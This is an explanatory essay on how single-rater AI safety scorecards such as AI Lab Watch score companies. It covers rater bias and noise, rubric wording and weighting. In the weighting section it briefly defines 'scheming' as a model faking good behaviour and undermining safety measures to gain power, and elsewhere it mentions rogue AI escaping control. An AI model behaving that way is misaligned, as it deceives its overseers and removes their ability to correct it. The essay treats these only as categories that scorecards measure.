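# Scoring AI companies alone: how one rater's judgement goes wrong, and how reviewers, companies and the public can correct it

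## What a one-person scorecard is, and why people make them

An AI safety scorecard is a published table that scores several AI companies on the same criteria, such as whether they test new models for dangerous abilities or protect employees who report problems. Much of the evidence is public, but few people outside the field read the policy documents, technical reports and interviews that contain it, so the scorecard reduces it to a percentage or a letter grade. The rater is the person (or sometimes the language model) who reads the evidence and assigns the scores. On a single-rater scorecard, one person assigns all or nearly all of the scores and usually also sets the weights, which determine how much each criterion counts toward the total.

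AI Lab Watch is the main example. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, launched the website on 30 April 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me". Michael Keenan did most of the web development, but Stein-Perlman did the collecting and judging. He asked readers for collaborators, better criteria and an institution to house the project. He had originally hoped for public attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to get it. He published largely to find out whether the project was worth continuing.

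He continued for about seventeen months. The site's newsletter carried a dozen posts between May 2024 and June 2025, all by him. On 26 May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one, whose content he had redone from scratch. Stein-Perlman's *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025) also announced a sister site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the sister site as last changed on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September. In June 2026 the latest issue listed in a newsletter directory, Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, was from September 2025. Stein-Perlman now does research for longtermist philanthropy (giving aimed at the long-run future) and lists the site as a previous job. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he stopped, and nobody appears to have taken the site over.

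Three other projects divide the work differently. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how developers will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that one researcher gave the first scores in three of the four areas, a second did so in the fourth, and two more then reviewed everything. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

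Two raters independently score each company for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the companies can then contest the result. A Stanford research centre first published the index in October 2023, and the latest edition dates from 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, has a panel of outside experts set the grades in its AI Safety Index. Seven people set the grades for the Summer 2026 edition, which the institute's home page still listed on 2 December 2026.

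### The parts of a scorecard

All of these projects have the same parts. The table lists them, using the July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch (2025) as the example.

| Part | AI Lab Watch in July 2025 | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek | Which firms matter enough to include |
| Evidence | Public information | Which documents count, and whether to believe them |
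| Criteria | Actions a company can take, in seven categories such as risk assessment and planning | What a careful company would do |
| Scores | A percentage for each company | How far the evidence meets the criterion |
| Weights | A share of the total for each criterion and category | How much each one matters for safety, and how much it reveals |
| Total | A weighted average, from 1% for DeepSeek to 27% for Anthropic | Only how to round it |

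The last row is the sum of the category scores, each multiplied by its weight. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment, at a weight of 27%, contributed about 12 points to its total of 27 points. Everything above that row is somebody's opinion, and Stein-Perlman wrote on the front page that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls".

The choice of companies and evidence can matter just as much as the scores and weights that people tend to argue about. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve companies that had published a safety framework, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba were left out because they had neither made the promise nor published a framework. The Future of Life Institute chose companies by their rank on a public leaderboard of model capability, their continued investment in frontier systems and their region. Its table includes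 DeepSeek and Alibaba, and also Mistral, the French developer that came last. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, used all public documents as evidence. The later edition uses only the frameworks, partly because the amount companies publish varies so much that using all their documents could favour the bigger ones.

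The companies rank differently under that narrower reading. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and they note that AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They say the results differ because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while AI Lab Watch also gave credit for things like published safety research. If that is right, the scores could differ without either rater having made a mistake, because the two scorecards measured different things under a similar name.

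### Reliability, validity, bias and noise

An invented example helps to separate the ways a score can go wrong. A company called Northgate releases a model, and a scorecard rates the company from 0 to 100 on the criterion "outside experts test each model before release". Northgate reports, in two sentences, that an unnamed firm had access for nine days and that Northgate fixed "the main issues". The rubric, the written rules on what evidence earns which score, gives higher marks for more thorough testing but does not define "thorough". After reading the same two sentences, Anna gives 65 and Ben gives 40.

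Reliability is how closely scores for the same evidence agree between raters, or when the same rater scores it again later. A gap of 25 points between two raters on one criterion is poor reliability, but it doesn't show what kind of error caused it. Suppose Anna and Ben each score Northgate three times, months apart, having forgotten their earlier answers. Anna gives 60, 65 and 70, and Ben gives 30, 40 and 50. Suppose also that we know the right score under the rubric is 40, although nobody could know this in real life.

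Anna's scores average 65, which is 25 too high. That is bias, error that leans in one direction and does not cancel out when scores are averaged. Ben's scores average exactly 40, so he has no bias, but they jump around more. That unwanted scatter between judgements that should be the same is noise. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + variance of the scores

For Anna this comes to 625 + 17 = 642, and for Ben to 0 + 67 = 67. Anna's scores vary less than Ben's, but they are much less accurate. Working alone, she could re-score Northgate many times, stay within five points of her own average, and never learn that the average was off by 25 points. Seeing Ben's scores would alert her that something was wrong, but not which of them was wrong.

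The harm from Anna's bias depends on whether it affects all companies equally. If she scores every company 25 points too high, the scores are wrong but the ranking doesn't change. If she is generous only to Northgate, perhaps because she has friends there, Northgate moves above companies that should rank higher.

Validity is how far a score measures what its makers claim it measures, such as safety. Anna and Ben could agree on 40 every time and the score could still be a poor measure of whether Northgate's model is safe, because nine days of outside testing might miss the serious problems. Adding raters would not fix two similar problems that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their own ratings. A company with strong internal practices but thin documents can score below a company with weaker practices that writes more clearly, and a company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold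 even if it is too high to catch anything.

### The case for a single rater

One reason people still score companies alone is speed. Stein-Perlman posted about Google DeepMind's new safety framework on 17 May 2024, and the next day he published a critique that called it "weak and unambitious". A blog post is quicker to produce than a round of scoring, but he needed nobody's approval for either. The Future of Life Institute sent out its company survey on 20 April 2026, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published in July, which is reasonable for a panel but slow compared with the industry. SaferAI's paper scores a version of Anthropic's framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed.

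A related reason is that a one-person scorecard takes less money and work. SaferAI's researchers went through more than 100 pages of frameworks, scored 780 pairs of company and criterion, and wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. When a reader of the *Introducing AI Lab Watch* post suggested a more popular version, Stein-Perlman replied that one with expert scoring and a credible organisation behind it would be "effortful and costly and imperfect", even if he could do it. Another reader pointed out that SaferAI had planned to release its ratings that same April but had published nothing so far. Stein-Perlman published first without funding, but he spent most of his own working time on the site, and he said at the launch that feedback would decide whether he continued to do so.

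A lone rater can also apply the same standard to every company. If Stein-Perlman was strict about what counts as a plan, he could be strict with all seven. This is harder for a panel. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did not all grade every area, and each could decide how to weigh the evidence within an area. The institute acknowledges a tension between that discretion and consistency. One person's standard can also drift, through tiredness or a change of mind, so a lone rater has this advantage only if they check for drift.

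A person working alone can also be blunter than an organisation. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's letter opposing a California AI safety bill "wrong/deceitful" and said that Anthropic, the company at the top of his own table, basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency. An organisation with funders and partners might have softened both criticisms. Organisations can also have ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped to write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of twelve. SaferAI properly disclosed this in a footnote, but a person with no affiliations has less to disclose. He can still have strong views, and Stein-Perlman stated on the front page that he worries future AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe.

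That openness is part of the last argument for a one-person scorecard, which is that readers know who is responsible for each score. AI Lab Watch's scores came from one known person, who replied to readers in the comments. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so a company that gets a D can't tell which reviewer gave which grade.

But AI Lab Watch depended on one person's time, and the updates stopped when he moved to other work. Between the institute's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. AI Lab Watch's table predates whatever caused those changes, so it no longer gives readers a current view. SaferAI's ratings were still updated in July 2026, although the first author of its paper has also left. I wouldn't call the single-rater format doomed on the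 basis of one case, but this case counts against it.

### Who uses the scores

The clearest user of AI Lab Watch is another scorecard, published by the Future of Life Institute. The institute used Stein-Perlman's list of the safety research that companies publish for its section on existential safety. Its staff had to add papers that came out after his last update and companies he had never covered. The institute also took a set of indicators and the evidence behind them from SaferAI, but had its own reviewers do the scoring. It did not use either project's scores.

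Stein-Perlman wrote on his scorecard site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), which announced the rebuilt site, described it as mostly a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the interesting parts. A third commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, but nobody in the thread answered.

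Journalists, by contrast, want the grade. When the institute's index came out in July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C+ for Anthropic and the Cs for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An AFP story in Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), also reported that Anthropic ranked first. When Stein-Perlman launched his own scorecard, he had already predicted that one built for attention would have a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts doing the scoring, and criteria less focused on existential risk. He expected someone else to make one soon.

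There is less evidence about other users. Stelling and colleagues argue for such assessments by naming regulators, investors, campaigners and firms that build on the models as people who could use them, but this doesn't show that any of them do. The companies themselves show some interest. Five of the nine in the Summer 2026 index (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) filled in the institute's 35-question survey. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

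## Writing criteria that another person would score the same way

The reader who asked what a score of 37% on AI Lab Watch meant should have been able to find the answer in the rubric. If the rubric specifies what evidence earns 25% and what earns 50%, another person should reach a score close to the original rater's, and the company can work out what it would have to change. Three published rubrics for AI companies approach this in quite different ways.

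### Three published scales

The simplest scale has two values. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies 0 or 1 on each of 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model, and gave a source and a written justification for every score. The researchers chose yes-or-no scoring because a rater has to place only one cutoff, and a narrow question leaves less room for opinion. Simple indicators also overlap less, so a company is less likely to earn points twice for the same disclosure.

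Raters seldom disagree about items like these, but readers learn little about quality from the scores. Companies could earn the same point even when some had shared far less than others, and a company that fell just short got the same 0 as one that had disclosed nothing. Bommasani and colleagues tried to limit this by splitting complex indicators into smaller ones, which recovers some of the lost detail because five yes-or-no items give six possible totals. The raters still had to use judgement. When they thought a company deserved about half a point, they usually rounded up, and they read documents generously where the answer was unclear. A team that rounded down would have published lower scores from the same evidence.

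The researchers also gave the point to any developer that openly said it did not share the information. This makes some sense for a transparency index, although they admit that companies could exploit it. On a safety scorecard, the same rule would reward a company for announcing that it does no testing.

SaferAI uses seven steps. Stelling and colleagues apply the same wording to all 65 of their criteria:

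| Score | How far the company addresses the criterion | What else the rater should find |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | "not mentioned at all" | No sign that the company has considered it |
| 10% | "barely acknowledged" | Awareness of the idea, almost no detail |
| 25% | "partially addressed" | Early thinking about implementation, sparse detail |
| 50% | "moderately addressed" | Partial implementation, a structured approach, important gaps |
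| 75% | "well addressed" | Implementation that appears thorough, minor gaps |
| 90% | "addressed excellently" | Complete and mature implementation that covers edge cases |
| 100% | "fulfilled to the highest possible standard" | Exemplary implementation in every respect |

Each criterion also has a checklist. To score well on defining its risk tolerance, for instance, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area. It can give a figure for economic damage from cyberattacks or for deaths from biological weapons, or it can describe a scenario.

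A graded scale can separate a passing mention from a worked-out procedure, which a yes-or-no item can't. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion. Each such disagreement changes the criterion's score by 25 points. If all 65 criteria counted equally, three such calls in one company's favour would raise its total by more than the one point that separates Meta from Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking.

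The wording is also ambiguous about how to score a detailed plan that nobody has carried out yet. The lowest steps mostly describe how much a company has written, while the steps from 50% upwards also refer to implementation. But SaferAI reads only the companies' safety frameworks, which consist largely of promises. Anna could give such a plan 75% because it is detailed, Ben could give it 25% because it has no results, and both could quote the scale in support.

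Letter grades leave the most to the rater. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria. One is credibility, which asks how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. Another is compliance, which asks how likely the company is to follow it. Under the seven criteria sit 21 indicators, such as whether the framework has adequate safety margins. Each grade combines three judgements:

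| Grade | Satisfies the criterion | Room for improvement | Effort, given the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully | Marginal | Clearly commensurate |
| B | Mostly | Minor | Appears commensurate |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable | Just short of commensurate |
| D | Partially | Major | Not commensurate |
| E | Minimally | Significant weaknesses | Clearly not commensurate |
| F | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from commensurate |

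These grades can reflect flaws that the other two scales miss. A long and complete framework based on a mistaken idea of how AI might cause harm could earn most of the points on a checklist and still get an E for credibility. But the rubric has no rule for grading a framework that fits one grade in the first column and another in the third. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. They consider the vagueness partly an advantage, because it may be hard to specify exactly what a good framework contains.

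The last column worries me more than the middle rows. Two graders can agree on every fact about a framework and still grade it differently, because they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and so about how much effort is enough.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

"Has good whistleblower protection" is the sort of criterion that a lone rater might write on the first day. Suppose that Northgate, the invented company that Anna and Ben score, publishes this policy on its website:

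"Current and former employees and contractors can report concerns through an anonymous hotline. We do not tolerate retaliation. We aim to respond promptly and may refer serious matters to the board. From 1 March we will release everyone from non-disparagement agreements that cover safety."

Anna thinks this covers the main points and gives it 70. Ben notices how little Northgate has committed to and gives it 30. The criterion allows both scores because it doesn't define "good".

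The first step is to replace "good" with things that a policy either has or lacks. The rater doesn't need to invent them. The Future of Life Institute divided the quality of a whistleblowing policy into 29 sub-indicators, which it took from an international standard, business guidelines and an EU directive, with some additions specific to AI. Some are very concrete. For example, one is whether the company confirms in writing within seven days that it has received a report, and only OpenAI scored any points on it in the Summer 2026 edition. Others leave more room for judgement, because the institute rated each one from 0 to 10. Anthropic got 9 and OpenAI 7 for the range of people their policies protect, but the published table doesn't show which groups account for the two-point difference. A separate yes-or-no item for each group would show which ones each policy covers.

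The rubric should list the kinds of document that count as evidence and set a cut-off date. For each point, the rater should save a copy of the page and quote the sentence that earned it. The choice of documents can greatly affect the score. The Future of Life Institute found no public-facing whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, only a code of conduct with some of the same protections. Google still averaged 5.6 out of 10, just behind Anthropic's 5.7, because the institute also counted what Google had written in the company survey. If only public documents had counted, the gap would probably have been much wider.

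**The criteria should set a default for missing evidence.** The institute gave 0 points where it had no information. Zero is a better default than skipping the item, which rewards secrecy. A company that published good answers to two questions out of eight and hid the rest would score 100% if the rater skipped the blanks and 25% if the rater counted them as zeros. But a zero alone doesn't show whether a policy is bad or unknown. Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions and averaged 0.0, which may or may not reflect how it treats its staff. The rater can show the difference by writing "not found" next to the zero.

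**A written rule helps raters score promises the same way.** Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" below "we will", because one purpose of a safety framework is to settle in advance what the company will do when danger arrives. Their general scale doesn't set the size of the deduction. A simple rule for Northgate would be one point for a practice already in force, half a point for a firm promise with a date or a trigger that outsiders can check, and nothing for "may", "aim to" or "where appropriate".

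With these rules, the vague criterion becomes eight items:

| Item | Evidence in Northgate's policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read the full policy without logging in | On the company website | 1 |
| The policy covers former employees and contractors | Stated | 1 |
| People can report anonymously and investigators can reply to them | A hotline, but no mention of replies | 0 |
| Reports about executives go straight to the board | "may refer serious matters" | 0 |
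| The company acknowledges every report within seven days | "aim to respond promptly" | 0 |
| The policy lists forbidden kinds of retaliation, such as dismissal | Only a general statement | 0 |
| Non-disparagement agreements do not cover safety concerns | Promised from 1 March | ½ |
| The policy covers breaches of the company's own safety framework | Not found | 0 |

Northgate gets 2.5 points out of 8, or 31%, and Anna and Ben should now both reach that score. If they don't, they can find the exact item they scored differently. It may well be the third, because that item combines two requirements and Anna may want to give half a point for the hotline. Splitting it into two items would resolve that disagreement.

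Worked examples help with any remaining ambiguity. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives every indicator a name, a short definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. One new indicator is whether the developer discloses a whistleblower protection policy. The text that earned Northgate 31% above might well pass this indicator outright.

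Rewriting criteria makes old and new scores no longer comparable. Wan and colleagues report that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but between those years they changed many of the indicators, the set of companies and some of the ways of collecting information. Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The averages alone can't show how much of the rest came from harder questions. A rater who rewrites a rubric should score at least a few companies under both versions.

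### What a critic found in AI Lab Watch's criteria

The most detailed criticism of AI Lab Watch's first criteria came from Dan H, a commenter on the launch post. He is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, because he writes as someone at the centre about a bill it co-sponsored. Many of the problems he found could occur in any rubric written by one person.

One fault was counting the same thing several times. In the training category, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight" (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) as for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Hendrycks thought the same research also earned credit under two other headings. The company didn't have to use the technique on its main models, and it could present ordinary work on more capable AI as oversight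 research.

Stein-Perlman's critic also objected to giving points for voluntary commitments, which he called "easily breakable". Yet elsewhere in the comment he was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, partly because it had signed a set of White House commitments and so, he reasoned, must be checking for the relevant dangers. This isn't entirely consistent, because if commitments are so easy to break, signing them doesn't show that a company is doing the checks. An explicit rule for scoring promises would have exposed the problem to both him and Stein-Perlman.

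Hendrycks thought the security and governance scores ranked the wrong companies highest. He argued that large technology companies have protected valuable assets for years, and that their established procedures make it harder for a leader to act alone than at a startup. He asked why the scoring gave no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

SaferAI later scored both, and the results don't clearly favour the older companies. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a dedicated risk executive in any detail. It scored 75%, and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit. Microsoft or Google could still have strong internal controls that their safety frameworks leave out. Security is even harder to judge from outside. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models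 from theft, so the Future of Life Institute doesn't try to assess it. Hendrycks was therefore arguing from the companies' size and experience. A ranking that contradicts his argument is a good reason to re-read the criterion, but it doesn't prove the criterion wrong.

His broadest complaint was that the site's stated focus was "extreme risks", but its scores mainly measured protection against rogue AI (systems that escape human control) and gave less attention to risks such as biological weapons. He wanted the site to say this at the start instead of presenting itself as a general safety tracker. He also noted that Meta publishes dozens of papers it calls alignment research, although the site credited labs like Meta with basically none. He didn't consider those papers safety work himself, but he wanted a definition of safety work that didn't depend on which community had written the papers.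 Overall, he found the criteria "a little too quirky" to put social pressure on companies.

Stein-Perlman replied that the feedback was very helpful. He said he had some factual disagreements and might add them later. He also offered to consider a detailed defence if readers now suspected the site was full of mistakes.

The clearest admission was about open-weight releases, which let anyone download the files needed to run a model. Hendrycks said that the deployment category seemed to penalize them. Another commenter, who had given feedback on the project before the launch, at first disagreed, then looked again and called it a bug. The first criterion allowed a company to release weights if it had named a risk-assessment result that would make it stop. But other criteria required safeguards such as checking customers' identities, which a company can't consistently enforce once anyone can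 download the model. A company with an excellent risk assessment and a fairly harmless model would therefore still lose points.

Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw, and said his own site wrongly stated that the criteria required private weights. He had not put much effort into it because he didn't expect it to change any company's score. He suggested accepting either the safeguard or a demonstrated readiness to introduce it at a stated danger threshold, provided the threshold was not too high. The other commenter saw that this would bring back points for promises, and insisted that for security only demonstrated protection should count. That seems right, because a company could start checking its customers fairly quickly, but good security takes years to build, as Hendrycks had pointed out. One rule for promises may therefore not suit every criterion.

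The same commenter suspected that any scorecard of this kind has to be somewhat arbitrary about which safeguards it requires. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI partly address this by sometimes using the higher of two scores when a company can reach the same goal in different ways, such as testing a model itself or having outsiders test it.

### Criteria that carry the scorer's views

Larger organisations also write their own positions into their criteria. The Future of Life Institute's index has ten indicators for information sharing, and one is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. That statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The indicator's definition describes the statement as an open letter with a broad coalition behind it, but does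 not name its organiser.

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October, the day of the launch, that the institute itself organised the initiative. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which has a later date on the institute's website, also states that the institute launched it. The release lists Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers who set the index's grades, among the signatories. Another of the ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

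The effect on the grades is probably small. If every indicator and every category counted equally, the statement would make up about 1.7% of the total, although the reviewers could weigh it as they liked. Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed, and it still got a D for information sharing. A few employees had signed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no corporate leaders had.

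A company could publish everything it knows and still oppose a ban on superintelligence, so endorsing the ban isn't information sharing. There is still a reasonable case for scoring the endorsement somewhere. The institute argues that it publicly commits people to restraint, and anyone who thinks superintelligence could be catastrophic will care which companies would accept a ban. The indicator would be easier to defend under a heading about policy positions, with the institute's role stated in the definition, so that readers who disagree could leave it out.

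SaferAI's benchmark also draws on in-house work. Stelling and colleagues took its criteria from a risk-management framework that SaferAI's Siméon Campos and others had proposed, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They explain this openly and call the standard aspirational, so a reader who doubts that AI companies should work like nuclear operators can at least see why the scores are low.

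### What tighter rules leave out

In a comment on the launch post, a reader suggested that AI Lab Watch should score transparency, including whether companies publish enough for the public to judge their safety culture. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to demonstrate that, and added that criteria should ideally be "objectively evaluable". The reader's suggestions included anonymous staff surveys, published governance documents and rewards for whistleblowers. Two raters could easily agree on whether a company had done these things, but a company could do several of them and still have a culture in which people are afraid to speak.

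The main trade-off in writing criteria is that tighter rules raise reliability but can lower validity, because they pull the rubric towards whatever is easy to check. Northgate could raise its score from 31% to 100% by asking a lawyer to add a few sentences to its policy. Meta got 4.7 out of 10 for its whistleblowing policy, which the Future of Life Institute called reasonable but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Stelling and colleagues say they score whether commitments are present, not whether they are any good. A company can earn marks for promising outside audits and then pick auditors with too little expertise or independence, or break the promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

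A formula from the theory of psychological testing shows why neither extreme is best. It treats reliability as a number from 0 to 1:

correlation of the scores with safety = correlation of the thing scored with safety × √reliability

A criterion can be far more reliable without being a better guide to safety, as two invented versions of the whistleblower criterion show. In the loose version, raters judge whether staff can really speak up. This correlates with safety at 0.8, but raters disagree so much that the reliability of their scores is only 0.49. Multiplying the correlation by the square root of the reliability gives the scores' correlation with safety, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In the strict version, raters judge what the policy contains. This correlates with safety at only 0.6, but the scores have a reliability of 0.81, so their correlation with safety is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Slightly different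 numbers would make the strict version the better guide, and nobody knows the real numbers for AI companies.

A rater can use both a checklist and personal judgement without combining them into one number. The Future of Life Institute has separate indicators for how public a whistleblowing policy is, how good the written policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. A lone rater could publish a checklist score that anyone can reproduce, alongside a clearly labelled personal judgement of whether the policy would protect an employee who reported a dangerous model.

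## Setting weights and testing whether they decide the ranking

To turn many scores into one total, most scorecards take a weighted average:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a company's score in one category and each w is that category's weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. The weights work as exchange rates between categories. AI Lab Watch gave risk assessment 27% and planning 6%, so a company that lost one point on risk assessment would need four and a half more points on planning to make it up. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many measures into a single index, points out that people usually choose weights to express how important something is, even though the weights in a weighted average determine how easily a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another.

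The last scores on AI Lab Watch show how much these choices can matter. The table below gives them in percent, as they stood when Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The rows for information sharing and planning date from July.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 34 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
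| Scheming prevention | 21 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 70 | 52 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk information sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total, published weights** | | 28.2 | 20.5 | 18.4 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
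| **Total, equal weights** | | 26.3 | 19.6 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

"Scheming" means a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Allowing for rounding, the totals match the 20% for DeepMind and 5% for Meta that Stelling and colleagues quote from the site. With equal weights, the top three companies stay in the same order, but xAI moves above Meta.

### Where the weights come from

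Stein-Perlman chose his weights alone. AI Lab Watch explained that they reflected both how important a category currently was for safety and how much its criteria revealed about a company. These considerations can conflict. Protecting a model from the best state hackers may be very important, but outsiders can learn very little about how well a company does it. A reader who sees 12% for security can't tell whether Stein-Perlman thought it only moderately important, or very important but hard to judge. He could have avoided this by publishing separate numbers for importance and quality of evidence.

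The OECD warns that giving more weight to well-measured items favours whatever is easy to measure. Larger projects still do this. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) rank 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. Government policy makes up 60% of the total, background conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and the work of civil society groups 10%. They set the civil society weight low partly because the data vary so much between countries, and they hope to raise it when the data improve.

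Equal weights, the most common choice, are a judgement that everything on the list matters equally, even though they look neutral. The OECD notes that they can hide the lack of any real basis for the weights. They also make each topic's share of the total depend on how the rater divides up the list. If AI Lab Watch weighted its seven categories equally, planning would make up 14% of the total. If Stein-Perlman then split planning into planning for evaluations and planning for safety research, the two together would make up 25%, even if nobody had decided that planning mattered more.

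The same thing happens inside categories, because weights multiply down the levels of a rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a table of scores for five companies, prints the weight at each level. Governance is 25% of the total, advice and challenge is 20% of governance, and having an executive risk officer is 17% of that, so having one counts for 0.85% of the total. Anthropic's 75% on this criterion added about 0.6 points to its overall score. Having a clear owner for every key risk counts for 1.6%, nearly twice as much. Readers can't see such differences when a rater publishes only the top-level weights, and the rater may not have noticed them either.

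A third method is to ask several experts to divide 100 points among the categories and then average their answers. This makes the experts face the trade-off, since they can give more points to security only by taking them from another category. The OECD recommends this method for no more than 10 to 12 items, because a longer list puts too much strain on the experts. AI Lab Watch's seven categories are within that limit. SaferAI's 65 criteria are too many to score at once, but experts could first divide points among its four areas and then within each one.

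Adeleke and colleagues based their weights on an exercise like this from the index's first edition. The participants all came from the project's core team, so the exercise made the team's opinions explicit but added none from outside. A lone rater could easily get a wider range of opinions by emailing the list of categories to five people who disagree about AI risk. The spread of their answers would be at least as useful as the average, because it would show how far reasonable weights can differ.

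Index builders can also derive weights from patterns in the data. In *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides, Kovacic includes such methods but says no single approach suits every index. These methods make little sense for AI companies, because seven companies are too few to give stable results for seven categories and a statistical pattern doesn't show what matters for safety.

### Why a large weight can have little effect

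A category affects the ranking only if companies score differently on it. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are unrelated, and publication scores have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the totals, although their official weight is only a third. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the others, but this is a slip. The shares must add up to 100%, which leaves 11% each.)

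Overlap between categories has a similar effect. If all three scores vary equally but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, teaching has almost three times the influence of publications. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a lecturer complaining that research has become dispensable. Hendrycks raised the same problem when he complained that the first version of AI Lab Watch counted the same oversight research under several headings.

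One way to measure a category's real influence is its "effective weight". This is the covariance between the category's weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total, and the effective weights add up to 100%. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure, partly because effective weights can be negative, but none of them is negative for AI Lab Watch:

| Category | Stated weight | Range of scores | Largest gap it creates in the totals | Effective weight |
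|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 0–44 | 11.9 points | 45% |
| Scheming prevention | 21% | 2–8 | 1.3 points | 3% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 0–70 | 9.8 points | 32% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0–14 | 1.7 points | 6% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0–5 | 0.6 points | 2% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 0–35 | 2.8 points | 8% |
| Planning | 6% | 0–26 | 1.6 points | 4% |

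Risk assessment and safety research together have 41% of the stated weight but account for 77% of the differences between companies. Scheming and security together have a third of the stated weight and account for about 5%. Anthropic came first even though it scored 4% on preventing scheming, below DeepMind's 8%. Someone who looked only at the stated weights might wrongly conclude that it came first because it does more to prevent scheming.

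The 21% weight on scheming could still be right. It lowers every company's total except DeepSeek's, which is reasonable if Stein-Perlman was right that scheming matters a lot and that no company was ready for it. Without that category, Anthropic's total would be 35 instead of 28. The weight would also start to affect the ranking once one company made real progress. If DeepMind had raised its scheming score from 8% to 50%, its total would have been 29, putting it ahead of Anthropic.

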